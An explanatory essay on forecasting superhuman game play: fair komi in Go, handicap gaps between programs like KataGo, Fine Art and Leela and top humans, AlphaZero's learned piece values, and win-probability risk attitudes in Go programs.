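Go players have had to decide how many points the first move is worth. Black starts, so White receives a fixed number of points, called komi, in compensation. A short-lived Japanese organisation used 4.5 points in the early 1920s. In 1955 a Japanese tournament adopted 5.5, which became standard for decades. The Japanese Go association raised it to 6.5 in 2002 because Black was winning 51.855% of games. Korea also uses 6.5, while China and the American Go Association have moved to 7.5.

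These numbers were tournament rules, and organisers introducing a new rule may have preferred to start low, so 4.5 was not necessarily anyone's best estimate. A clearer example of an estimate comes from the Go historian John Fairbairn, who put the value at about 5 in a 1977 book.

In August 2020 KataGo's author, writing under the name lightvector, in *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, published the program's estimates of how often Black would win at different values of komi. On the full board they were:

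| Komi | Black's win rate, Japanese rules | Black's win rate, Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 56% | 55% |
| 6 | 52% | 56% |
| 6.5 | 49% | 56% |
| 7 | 45% | 49% |
| 7.5 | 42% | 41% |

The fairest komi is 6.5 under Japanese rules and 7 under Chinese rules. Fairbairn's estimate was 1.5 to 2 points too low. The Japanese association's 6.5 matches KataGo's estimate, but the association arrived at it by counting results after decades of play, which is easier than working out the value from the rules.

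The flat stretch in the Chinese column comes from the scoring. Chinese rules count stones as well as surrounded points, and the board has 361 points. If the players divide all of them, one total is odd and the other even, so the margin must be odd. Black cannot win by exactly 6, and so needs a margin of at least 7 whether komi is 5.5 or 6.5. At 7.5 Black needs at least 9. The exceptions are games that end with an odd number of neutral points. Chinese organisers who want to avoid draws therefore have to favour one player, and by KataGo's estimate 7.5 favours White slightly more than 6.5 would favour Black.

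The fair komi for KataGo may differ from the fair komi under perfect play. Between perfect players, Black would win every game if komi was too low, draw if it was exactly right, and lose every game if it was too high. KataGo comes close to this on a 7 by 7 board under Japanese rules, where Black's rate falls from 99% to 50% to 3% as komi rises from 7.5 to 8 to 8.5. On the full board, two points of komi change the rate by only 14 percentage points. KataGo must therefore still be making mistakes that often matter more than a point or two, and lightvector leaves open whether the perfect value under Japanese rules is 6 or 7. Mistakes also explain how Black could win 56% of KataGo's games at a komi of 5.5 but under 52% of Japanese professionals' games, since people make larger mistakes, which more often outweigh a small advantage.

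Later work on small boards shows which estimates hold up under deeper search. KataGo's opening books are collections of positions the program has analysed at length. On 7 by 7, the main lines hardly changed as the book grew fiftyfold, though this is not a proof. On 8 by 8, the program several times rated a line as a draw after millions of visits and later found that it lost. An expansion of the 9 by 9 books in February 2026 also changed various lines from draws to wins or losses, or the reverse. But the best komi for that board is the same as in 2020, 6 under Japanese rules and 7 under Chinese rules.

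## How far above the best humans: handicap forecasts and results

Once a program wins nearly every even game, its score no longer shows how much better it is. A handicap can measure the gap, because players can increase the weaker side's head start until both sides win equally often. Go and chess players gave each other handicaps long before computers could play, so they could forecast the gap in familiar units.

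In a two-stone game of Go, Black puts two stones on the board before White's first move, and White gets only half a point of komi instead of about seven. In an August 2026 interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse valued this head start at about 18 points (Lantz, in *Go Lives*). Each further stone adds about 14 points, according to a contributor to Vargo's forum thread *KataGo : How many stones ?* (2020) who had studied professional handicap games in 1976. Three stones are therefore worth a little over 30 points.

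### The old estimates in Go

Go players used to ask how large a handicap a top professional would need against God, meaning a perfect player. Bruce Wilcox wrote in his book *EZ-GO* that most estimates put God three ranks above top professionals, or about three stones. He added that one professional reportedly would not bet his life against God with a handicap of less than four stones. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005) quotes the passage, so the estimate is at least ten years older than AlphaGo's first win over a professional.

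Other versions of the story circulate on Go forums. In *Human level far below the optimum*, one contributor recalls a top professional saying he could play God on three stones, and another thinks it was Otake Hideo. A contributor to *How much stronger can AI be?* remembers Shin Jin-seo, now the world's top player, saying he was three stones from perfect and would bet everything he had on a four-stone game. These are second-hand memories, and several may come from the same remark, but the handicap in each is three or four stones.

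BobMyers tried to calculate the gap between professionals and a perfect player. Professionals reviewing a game often find a move that would have won it for the loser. If they can do this for half of all lost games, someone who played as well as the reviewers would win 75% of games against ordinary professionals, which he took to be worth a stone and a half. He then assumed that a perfect player's advantage would be three times as large, or 4.5 stones. Another contributor, who had watched a lot of professional analysis on Japanese television, doubted that reviewers find a clear win nearly so often. Nothing in the calculation supports the multiplier of three either.

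### Two stones from Fine Art

Tencent's program Fine Art soon made a comparison possible. After an upgrade on 10 January 2018, it won 30 of 34 games against professionals on a Go server while giving them a two-stone handicap, according to the International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap*. It beat Ke Jie, then among the strongest players in the world, in 77 moves.

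If two stones had been the right handicap, Fine Art would have won about half the games. It won 88%, so the gap was larger. Contributors to BobMyers' thread give figures from 67% to 83% for how often a player one stone stronger wins a level game. By these figures, an 88% win rate adds one to three stones to the two Fine Art was already giving, for a total of three to five. The lower end is more plausible, because the percentages come from amateur play and professionals waste less of a head start. The games were also fast and casual. Morse says such games allow each player a minute a move, and that Fine Art still wins about 90% of them.

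Results with KataGo were similar. In January 2020, a contributor to *katago Handicap games* estimated from KataGo's games against a much weaker program that KataGo could give strong professionals two or three stones. The thread *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?* mentions that Yoonyoung, a professional, lost every game of a video series to KataGo, mostly with three stones, and that Choi Cheolhan, another professional, won with two.

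### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

In July 2026 Shin played KataGo three times with two stones, for a large cash prize and a car. He lost the first game and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha, 2026) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* that most people in the Go world had not expected him to win the match and would have counted a single win as a success. The report came out after the match, but the expectation agrees with Fine Art's record, since someone who wins 12% of two-stone games has about a 4% chance of winning at least two out of three.

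Shin was better than most of Fine Art's opponents, and the conditions helped him. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Morse also thinks the organisers turned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap.

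Shin's approach also mattered. In the second game he chose a long, memorised corner sequence, which filled part of the board before KataGo could complicate it. In the third he avoided fights. Since he started about 18 points ahead, he gave up roughly 14 points in one game and 7 in the other. The 7-point loss is about the normal komi, but it is weak evidence that he could play KataGo almost evenly without a handicap, because a player who is far ahead can choose safe moves that a level game would not allow. Morse raises the possibility but does not believe it.

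The best programs seem to be two to four stones stronger than top professionals, depending on the player and the time limits. The old estimate of three stones is in the middle of this range, but it was for perfect play, which KataGo has not reached. A perfect player would be stronger than KataGo by an unknown amount, so the estimate was probably not too high but may have been too low.

### The extra rook in chess

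The corresponding belief in chess was that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent in a slow game. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a report from the Leela Chess Zero project, says this was considered obvious for decades. That is a description from late 2025 rather than a dated forecast, but anyone could have argued for the belief much earlier, because a rook counts as five pawns, far more than a player usually needs to win. The argument is surely right about perfect play, but it does not follow that a master will win.

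The Leela project runs versions of its engine that start without one or more pieces. On 29 November 2025, members of the Jerusalem chess club played these bots, with each player given 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela started 31 of the games without a rook and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, although it played at blitz speed and in up to twelve games at once. The players could win money, and the organisers took steps to prevent cheating.

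Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, this is 155 points above their average, a performance rating of 2321. With so few games, chance could easily move this figure by 60 points. The figure is probably a little low, because most of the players were young, and young players are often better than their ratings. Leela also often allowed early draws by repetition, which weaker players accepted. Against titled players, it had 9 wins, 5 draws and 3 losses, a performance rating of 2417.

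Winning was hard even with an extra rook. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. The website Lichess measures accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's.

Results against stronger players come mostly from blitz:

| Leela's opponents | Handicap | Time for each player | Leela's result | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem players, 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 71% |
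| Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 75% |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses | 68% |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 14 points to 2 | 88% |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | 14 points to 20 | 41% |

The games against top-50 grandmasters probably include the rook-odds match played by Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura expected the extra rook to help him much more than the extra knight had, and was surprised to lose. Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, wrote this after the match, and his account is our only evidence of what Nakamura expected. Nakamura did do better with the extra rook than with the extra knight, by about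 200 Elo points.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games, with Leela starting without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, and Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Of the grandmasters and international masters who tried, only Xiong succeeded, according to Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The next best at the slower speed, the international master Felix Xie, lost 25–32.

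Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that blitz proves nothing because players at that speed make simple oversights. Replying in *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) agreed that the bot's performance would be several hundred Elo points lower with long time limits. The rook-odds results support this estimate. Leela's performance was 2909 in blitz against the top grandmasters and 2321 in Jerusalem, almost 600 points lower.

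For slow games, the Leela project estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. The knight estimate is based on very few slow games. If the rook estimate is right, a player rated 2800 should score about 90% with that advantage. The old belief was therefore wrong about masters, whose ratings start at around 2200, but probably right about the best grandmasters in slow games.

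### Choosing moves in a lost position

The Go estimate may have done better because it concerned a perfect player, whereas the chess bots aim to make a fallible opponent make mistakes. When every move loses against perfect play, a perfect player has no reason to prefer one move to another. Ordinary engines have a similar problem because they assume the opponent will find the best reply.

Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and White, a rook down, has two possible moves. After a quiet move, White's expected result is −0.95 against the best reply and −0.94 against a typical human reply. The other move sets a trap and is worth −0.99 against the best reply, but a human misses that reply 30% of the time, and White's expected result is then +0.5. An ordinary engine scores each move against the best reply, so it plays the quiet move. An engine that models human replies values the trap at 0.7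 × (−0.99) + 0.3 × 0.5, or about −0.54, so it sets the trap.

The Leela bots began as the ordinary engine with a contempt setting, which makes it assume a weaker opponent. Volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps, on up to half a million games in which Leela started a piece down against a network that imitated people. The two sides never swapped colours, so the new network learned how to play one colour and how humans play the other. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that these networks were much stronger at odds than contempt alone. A later change to the search keeps the predicted human replies fixed. Without it, the search would gradually find the best reply to each trap and assume the opponent would find it too.

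If the explanation is right, ordinary engines should do much worse at odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports two results at knight odds with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. A specially trained Leela scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses (83%) against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Komodo Dragon, another very strong engine, scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses (33%) in three matches against grandmasters. The difference is about 400 Elo points, but training may not account for all of it, because the engines and opponents differed and Lenderman's match was unofficial. Kaufman says that in his tests against networks that imitate people, the odds bots were far better than any normal engine, though he gives no figures.

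He disagrees, however, that the bots succeed only by tricking humans. A player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, since having 8 pieces against 9 is better than having 4 against 5. He therefore expects the odds bots to do better than normal engines against traditional engines too, though by a smaller margin than against humans. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in Leela's odds games, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves.

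According to Morse, KataGo's training included games in which one side could search more than the other. When KataGo gives a handicap, it plays as if it can search more than its opponent, and chooses complications that a weaker player might not work out. So at least some handicap results in Go, as in chess, come from programs that allow for a fallible opponent.

Tests from March 2020 show how much the right handicap depends on how the weaker side plays. Vargo had KataGo play itself, with up to 1,600 visits a move for White and 35 simulations for Black. White gave three stones and won 24–11. KataGo's author then released a version that plays more cautiously when it receives stones. Vargo gave this version to Black, changed nothing else, and White lost 7–28. With 8,000 visits, White had won 6–4 while giving five stones, but it lost 4–6 to the cautious version while giving only three. The 8,000-visit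 matches had only ten games each, but the right handicap seems to have fallen by about two stones because Black played more safely. Shin's results when he avoided fights are consistent with this.

Special training therefore explains much of what happened in chess, but the focus on perfect play does not explain why the Go estimate was good. The professionals who talked of three stones presumably imagined an opponent who would try to make the game difficult, since a player indifferent among losing moves would be easy to beat. The Go estimate was also easier to get right because it concerned only top professionals, while the chess belief covered any master. The best grandmasters could probably still prove that belief right in a slow game.

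### Forecasting strength from computing power

Another way to forecast the size of the advantage is to extend a trend in computing power, as Hsu and colleagues did for chess machines in 1990. Andy Jones studied this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using AlphaZero-style programs for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Strength rose smoothly with the computing power used in training, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase, until play was nearly perfect. Doubling the computing power therefore added 500 × log₁₀ 2, or about 150 points, enough to win 70% of the games. Results on small boards also predicted the strength that a given amount of computing power would produce on larger ones.

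More search before each move also helps. Before the handicap tests, Vargo measured KataGo against an early version of another Go program. KataGo won about 32% of its games when it ran 16 simulations a move, 48% with 35 and 75% with 50. Roughly tripling the search added about 320 Elo points, though this is an imprecise estimate from informal tests.

Such trends hold only while the method stays the same. KataGo took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors to match ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero for Go, which had used thousands of processors. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* puts the reduction in computation at roughly a factor of 50. Someone forecasting from hardware alone would have expected KataGo to be much weaker.

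An Elo forecast does not predict the handicap either. A contributor to *Human level far below the optimum* imagines a player who is 1,000 Elo points below perfect play but still too strong for a perfect player to give a one-stone handicap. This is possible because a very strong player may lose almost every game without a handicap, but by only a point or two.

Computing power explains little of the improvement in the odds games. Kaufman thought that faster hardware had helped only modestly between Nakamura's two matches, and a larger network for queen odds added about 50 Elo points in tests against other bots. He credits much larger gains to training against human-like opponents and to changes in the search. A curve of Leela's strength in level games would not have shown these gains, because they came from choosing different moves in positions that rarely arise in level games.

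## What the pieces are worth

To judge a result at rook odds, we need some idea of what a rook is worth. Chess players have assigned numerical values to the pieces since the eighteenth century. These values describe good play in general, so they are also forecasts of how much each piece would matter in superhuman play.

### The human tables

Most beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Writers from Modena in Italy worked out these values in the eighteenth century. The values are not part of the rules, but players use them to judge exchanges. For example, giving up a rook for a knight loses 2 points, so a player who does this should get something else in return.

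In March 1999 the magazine *Chess Life* printed Kaufman's revision of the piece values. He thought it would be remarkable if such different pieces were all worth a whole number of pawns. From a database of about 925,000 games, he kept the nearly 300,000 in which both players were rated at least 2300. He then looked for games with a particular imbalance, such as a rook against a knight and two pawns, and calculated how far the players had performed above or below their ratings. By comparing imbalances that differed by one pawn, he could express the results in pawns.

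To keep out misleading games, he also required the imbalance to last for three full moves, so that a half-finished exchange didn't count. At least three pawns had to be on the board and at least three off it, which excluded most opening theory and very bare endgames.

Kaufman's statistics gave values of 3¼ pawns for a knight or a bishop, 5 for a rook and 9¾ for a queen. A player who still has both bishops gets an extra half pawn. Without that bonus, a bishop and a knight were equal to within a fiftieth of a pawn.

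### Recovering the values from AlphaZero's games

Since AlphaZero has no list of piece values to read off, Tomašev and colleagues estimated them from 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at about one second a move. For a position s, they counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move had than the opponent. They put these differences in a list d and predicted the result of the game with

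g(s) = tanh(w · d)

where w holds one weight for each type of piece. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, the range from a loss to a win. The researchers chose the weights that made the average of (z − g(s))² as small as possible, where z is the actual result. They also fitted a constant for the advantage of having the move. Finally, they divided every weight by the pawn's weight, so that a pawn is worth exactly 1.

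This curve is the Elo formula in another form. If one player's rating is D points higher and E is that player's expected score, then

2E − 1 = tanh(D × ln 10 / 800)

A pawn weight of 0.3, for example, would make an extra pawn worth about 104 rating points. The published values are ratios, so 0.3 is an assumption, but it is reasonable because Kaufman's figures for master games imply about 100 points for an average extra pawn.

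Take the puzzle in which AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 and later gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Suppose the rest of the material is equal, and ignore the constant. White has one more knight, one more bishop and one fewer queen, so with AlphaZero's values

w · d = 0.3 × (3.05 + 3.33 − 9.5) = −0.936

and tanh(−0.936) is about −0.73. That corresponds to an expected score of 13% for White. According to the analysis of the puzzle, however, White is better. The formula cannot take account of Black's exposed king, because it counts only pieces.

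The piece values estimated over thousands of games are close to the human ones. For comparison, the table includes an 1817 set credited to Philidor and one that Alan Turing published in 1953.

| Values, with a pawn as 1 | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Credited to Philidor, 1817 | 3.05 | 3.50 | 5.48 | 9.94 |
| Turing, 1953 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 10 |
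| Kaufman, 1999 | 3.25 | 3.25, plus 0.5 for a pair | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero's games, 2020 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |

All four of these human tables are within two-thirds of a pawn of AlphaZero's values for every piece. The 1817 set is the closest, but people have published dozens of tables, so one was bound to come close. The traditional values are a fairer test because nobody picked them after seeing AlphaZero's. They are almost exact for the knight and about half a pawn low for the queen.

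The bishop's value in AlphaZero's games is closer to Kaufman's than it seems. The formula has no term for the bishop pair, so any bonus for the pair must be included in the value of the bishop itself. In Kaufman's table, two bishops together are worth 7 pawns, or 3.5 each, which is 0.25 more than a knight. In AlphaZero's games, the difference is 0.28.

The rook is the worst match. AlphaZero's value for it is 5.63, just above the usual human range of 4.5 to 5.5 given by Tomašev and colleagues. AlphaZero's training did not reward quick wins, so its games run longer than human games and probably include more positions with few pawns, where rooks have open lines. This may explain the higher value. Some of the excess may also be noise, since the rook's value was lower under all nine altered rule sets discussed below.

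### Why AlphaZero still gives up material

In their 2018 overview, Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero seemed to place less value on material and would sacrifice it early for much later gains. This seems to conflict with a table of values so close to the traditional one.

The researchers divided every piece's weight by the pawn's, which explains part of the conflict. Suppose all material counted half as much in AlphaZero's evaluation, compared with everything else in the position. Every piece's weight would be halved, including the pawn's, so the table would be the same. But in the example above, the pawn's weight would be 0.15 instead of 0.3, and White's expected score after the queen sacrifice would be 28% instead of 13%. The table therefore can't show how much material as a whole matters compared with an exposed king, only what the pieces are worth relative to each other.

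The values are also averages. A knight can be worth three pawns on average even if a player sacrifices one in an unusual position where the attack is worth more. In human games too, some players are behind in material because their opponents outplayed them, and others because they gave it up for an advantage elsewhere. Kaufman assumed that, on average, the player who is behind has compensation for half of the missing material, so losing a pawn without compensation is equivalent to losing 200 rating points, twice the average he observed.

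A game against Stockfish shows how long the compensation can last. AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a pawn in an opening called the Anti-Moscow Gambit. With a pawn weight of 0.3, the formula gives a player one pawn down an expected score of 35%. AlphaZero let Black have a well-defended pawn on c3, two steps into White's half of the board, with no white pawn able to stop it. In return, AlphaZero's bishop got an open diagonal. For the next ten moves, AlphaZero mostly improved the positions of its pieces rather than rushing to attack or win the pawn back.

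By move 28 Black could do little except wait. If Black had tried to break out by pushing a pawn, AlphaZero could have given up a rook for a bishop and gained a winning attack. AlphaZero evened the material by capturing a pawn with its queen on move 37, and won twenty moves later.

This account of the game comes from *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (Nielsen, 2019), an article by the grandmaster who heads Magnus Carlsen's analysis team. Nielsen adds that the gambit was very popular in 2007, when he was helping Viswanathan Anand at the world championship. Players therefore already believed that White got enough for the pawn. AlphaZero's contribution in the opening was only to push a pawn on the side of the board earlier than they did.

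Giving up pawns and pieces for a long-term initiative worked against Stockfish, which Nielsen thinks most experts would have considered impossible. He wrote this two years after the first games came out, so it is weak evidence of what experts would have said in advance. Still, the belief would have been reasonable. A sacrifice often works because the defender makes a mistake, and Stockfish makes far fewer mistakes than people do.

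Players had also found it hard to judge what compensation was worth in human games. In 1994 Kasparov gave up a rook for a knight against Alexei Shirov, gaining only better-placed pieces and a better pawn structure. Kaufman at first thought, as he believes most masters did, that this could not be worth nearly two pawns. His later statistics showed that the sacrifice gave up the equivalent of only about a pawn and a quarter, because the queens, the other rooks and most of the pawns were still on the board. He still had to use his own judgment to decide whether Kasparov's active pieces were worth that much.

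Standard advice about the king is partly wrong. Players usually castle and leave the king behind a row of pawns, where it is sheltered but has few squares to move to. Nielsen describes a statistical finding from *Game Changer*, a book about AlphaZero by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, that AlphaZero seems to value free squares around its own king more than traditional engines do. A forecaster could not have worked this out from even a perfect table of piece values.

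Nielsen also warns against treating AlphaZero as a program that simply favors sacrifices. As Black it often plays a very solid opening, presumably because it has found nothing better. This suggests that people predicted the pieces' average values well and knew that activity and king safety could outweigh them, but did not know in which positions or for how long.

### What AlphaZero learned first

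AlphaZero's piece values changed during training, and researchers can track the changes by saving versions of the program along the way. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021) compared saved versions from a run of a million training steps. It used 100,000 positions from human games and fitted the same kind of formula as above, but to predict the network's own evaluation of each position instead of the result of the game.

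With only the differences in piece counts as inputs, the weights settled near the usual values after about 128,000 steps. So two methods give similar piece values, one using the results of AlphaZero's games and the other using its evaluations of positions from human games.

They then replaced the piece counts with six scores from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8: material, imbalance (how well the pieces on each side combine), king safety, mobility, threats and space. They scaled the scores so that their weights could be compared. Material began to predict AlphaZero's evaluation at about 16,000 steps. King safety, mobility and threats began to matter from about 32,000. Space began to matter later, and its weight stayed small. Imbalance contributed almost nothing.

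A chess teacher could have predicted much of this order, because beginners also learn to count pieces before they learn to judge an attack. Material also comes first because an extra queen is usually enough to beat a weak opponent regardless of king safety, so early self-play games give clear evidence about material and much less about anything subtler.

These weights show which human ideas correlate with AlphaZero's evaluation, but not how the network calculates it. The network might respond to something that merely tends to occur when a king is unsafe. Some evidence suggests that the network handles material in a more complicated way than a weighted sum. In the well-trained network, McGrath and colleagues could recover Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance more accurately from the early layers than from the later ones. They suggest that the network uses this information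 in further calculations, then either discards it or stores it in a form that a simple formula cannot recover.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied games from the same period. He received 100 games from each of three pairings of versions: 16,000 training steps against 32,000, 32,000 against 64,000, and 64,000 against 128,000. He gave his opinions before seeing the other measurements.

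Kramnik thought the 16,000-step version valued material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. The 32,000-step version valued material well, but it underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own, so it lost to long-term sacrifices by the 64,000-step version. The 128,000-step version predicted more accurately which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended successfully and won with the extra material.

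The last pairing shows that training improved AlphaZero's judgement of when a sacrifice works, which is compatible with ordinary values for the pieces. If training had simply taught the program to give less weight to material, the later version should have made more of the sacrifices. Instead, it also became better at refuting them.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactical skills, such as winning a piece by force, before positional ones. To check this, the researchers had each pair of saved versions play 1,000 games from ten tactical openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. These differences are small. If positional skill developed later, the quiet openings should eventually show the larger gain, but they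 had not by 128,000 steps.

### Values under other rules

Piece values depend on the rules. Kaufman calls it a coincidence that a bishop and a knight are nearly equal in chess. He says one knight is worth more than two bishops in Chinese chess, and one bishop is worth more than two knights in Japanese chess.

Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero separately on nine variants of chess and estimated the piece values for each variant in the same way, with a pawn always worth 1.

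| Variant | Change in the rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No-castling | No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemating the opponent wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
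| Self-capture | Players can take their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can also step backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can move two squares from their second or third row | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.3 |
| Torpedo | Pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can also step sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

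The direction of the largest changes follows from the rules. Extra moves make a pawn more useful, and because piece values are measured in pawns, every other piece is then worth less. Values should therefore be lower in the four variants that give pawns extra moves, and all sixteen are lower than in classical chess. They should also be lower in Torpedo than in Semi-torpedo, since Torpedo pawns can do everything Semi-torpedo pawns can and more, and they are lower for every piece.

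In Torpedo chess, the knight, bishop and queen each keep 74% or 75% of their classical value, as we would expect if the pieces had hardly changed and the pawn had become about a third more valuable. In Pawn-sideways chess, the same three pieces keep 59% to 62%, as if the pawn had become about two-thirds more valuable. The rook loses more than the others in both variants. Tomašev and colleagues noticed that AlphaZero often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns in Pawn-sideways games, which agrees with the estimates.

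The size of the changes is much harder to predict. The rules do not make it obvious that a sideways step would help a pawn more than a double step from any square. The argument works less well when pawns get weaker. If they lose their double step, the other pieces should be worth more pawns, but only the queen's value rose, by 0.12, and the other three fell slightly. The table gives no margins of error, so changes this small may be noise.

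The rook's fall to 4.76 when stalemate counts as a win is larger. One possible explanation is that an extra pawn would win more endgames if the defender could not draw by stalemate, but such an explanation is easy to find after seeing the number. The argument from pawn mobility has a similar weakness, because Tomašev and colleagues gave it together with their results. It is still a better argument, because it gets the direction right for several variants at once.

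### Values at other stages and against other opponents

Within ordinary chess, the values also change during a game. Rooks need open lines, which appear as pawns leave the board. Knights can jump over other pieces, which helps most on a crowded board. For each pawn a player has above five, Kaufman's 1999 article raises the value of that player's knights by 1/16 and lowers the value of the rooks by 1/8. With all eight pawns, a knight is worth about 3.44 pawns and a rook about 4.63. The difference between them is 1.19 pawns, compared with 1.75 when the player has five pawns.

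A blog post on Lichess estimates piece values from game data, separately for the middlegame and the endgame. In these estimates, the rook also gains value, from 4.02 pawns in the middlegame to 4.65 in the endgame, while the knight's value barely changes, from 2.87 to 2.89. The bonus for two bishops rises from 0.46 to 0.63, close to Kaufman's half pawn.

Handicap games measure piece values at the start of the game, when all the other pieces are still on the board. The Lc0 project used results from the odds bots that Kaufman runs to estimate how much each missing piece is worth to Leela, counting the f-pawn as 1. A knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 or slightly more, and a queen 8. The project regards the traditional values as endgame values that do not apply to the starting position.

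The gap of about one pawn between rook and knight is close to the 1.19 that follows from Kaufman's 1999 adjustments. He derived those from games between human masters, long before anyone could test them with a superhuman program. The queen's value of 8 is further from his 9¾. This may be partly because the unit is the f-pawn, which helps protect the king and is probably worth more than an average pawn at the start. If so, all the other values would be too low.

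A piece's value also depends on the opponent. The odds bots play to induce human mistakes, and a rook usually enters the game late, so a player with an extra rook may make mistakes before the rook becomes useful. Values from odds games therefore describe how much a piece helps people in practice, which may differ from how much it helps AlphaZero against itself.

One of Kaufman's 1999 forecasts has so far been wrong. He wrote that a strong player giving a large handicap would find it much easier to win without two rooks than without a queen, because rooks are weak while all the pawns are on the board. The Lc0 project reports that Leela does much better without its queen than without two rooks. But volunteers have trained networks for queen odds and not for two-rook odds, and the project expects that training for two-rook odds could change the result. Until then, we can't tell from the games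 whether Kaufman misjudged the pieces or Leela is just better prepared to play without a queen.

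## Attitude to risk when only the result counts

A Go player who is ahead can give up points to make the win safer. AlphaGo's objective counted only wins and losses, so a win by half a point was worth as much as a win by 50. From this alone, a forecaster could have predicted much about how the program would treat a lead.

### Half a point or twelve

Suppose a program is choosing between two moves late in a game. The safe move wins 97% of the time, by half a point, and the greedy move wins 94% of the time, by 12 points. To compare the average margins, suppose also that every loss is by 10 points.

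| Objective | Safe move | Greedy move | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 97% | 94% | Safe |
| Average margin | 0.97 × 0.5 − 0.03 × 10 ≈ 0.2 points | 0.94 × 12 − 0.06 × 10 ≈ 10.7 points | Greedy |

The second row hardly depends on the assumption about losses. The greedy move's losses would have to average about 185 points, on a 361-point board, for the safe move to have the better margin.

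A player with the same objective should do the opposite when behind. Suppose the final margin follows a bell curve, and a program expects to win by 10 points with a standard deviation of 10. Its chance of winning is 84%. If it can halve the standard deviation by giving up 3 points to settle a fight, its chance rises to 92%. For a program that expects to lose by 10, the same trade would cut its chance from 16% to less than 1%. That program should start a fight instead. Even if the fight lowers its expected margin by 3 points, its chance rises to 26% if the standard deviation doubles.

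So a program that counts only wins should avoid risks when ahead and take them when behind. This assumes that its estimates are right. For example, giving away 11 points is safe only if the program has not misjudged another part of the board.

### What programmers and players knew before AlphaGo

Go programmers had made this argument long before 2016. Chen (2004) wrote in *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees* that programs should maximise points only if they were gambling at a dollar a point. He described a tournament game in which his program, Go Intellect, led by about 20 points and needed only to protect one group of stones. It chose a move that seemed to gain more territory, and then lost the group and the game.

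Chen's remedy was to estimate the chance of winning. After move 100, he estimated it as ½(1 + S/F), where S is the lead in points and F is the number of points along borders that are still open. If the lead is 20 points and F is 40, the estimate is 75%. He added that the same lead would be almost a sure win for human experts, so the chance of winning depends on who is playing.

The new version did well in peaceful positions but was slightly weaker than the old one in life-and-death fights. Its estimates were poor in those fights, so having the right objective did not help there.

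Monte Carlo programs had an easier way, since they could count the playouts they won, but not all of them did so at first. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes the 2006 version of Crazy Stone, which used a playout's score as its value. By November 2007 Coulom was presenting a version that picked the move with the best winning rate, and he titled one slide of a game "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot".

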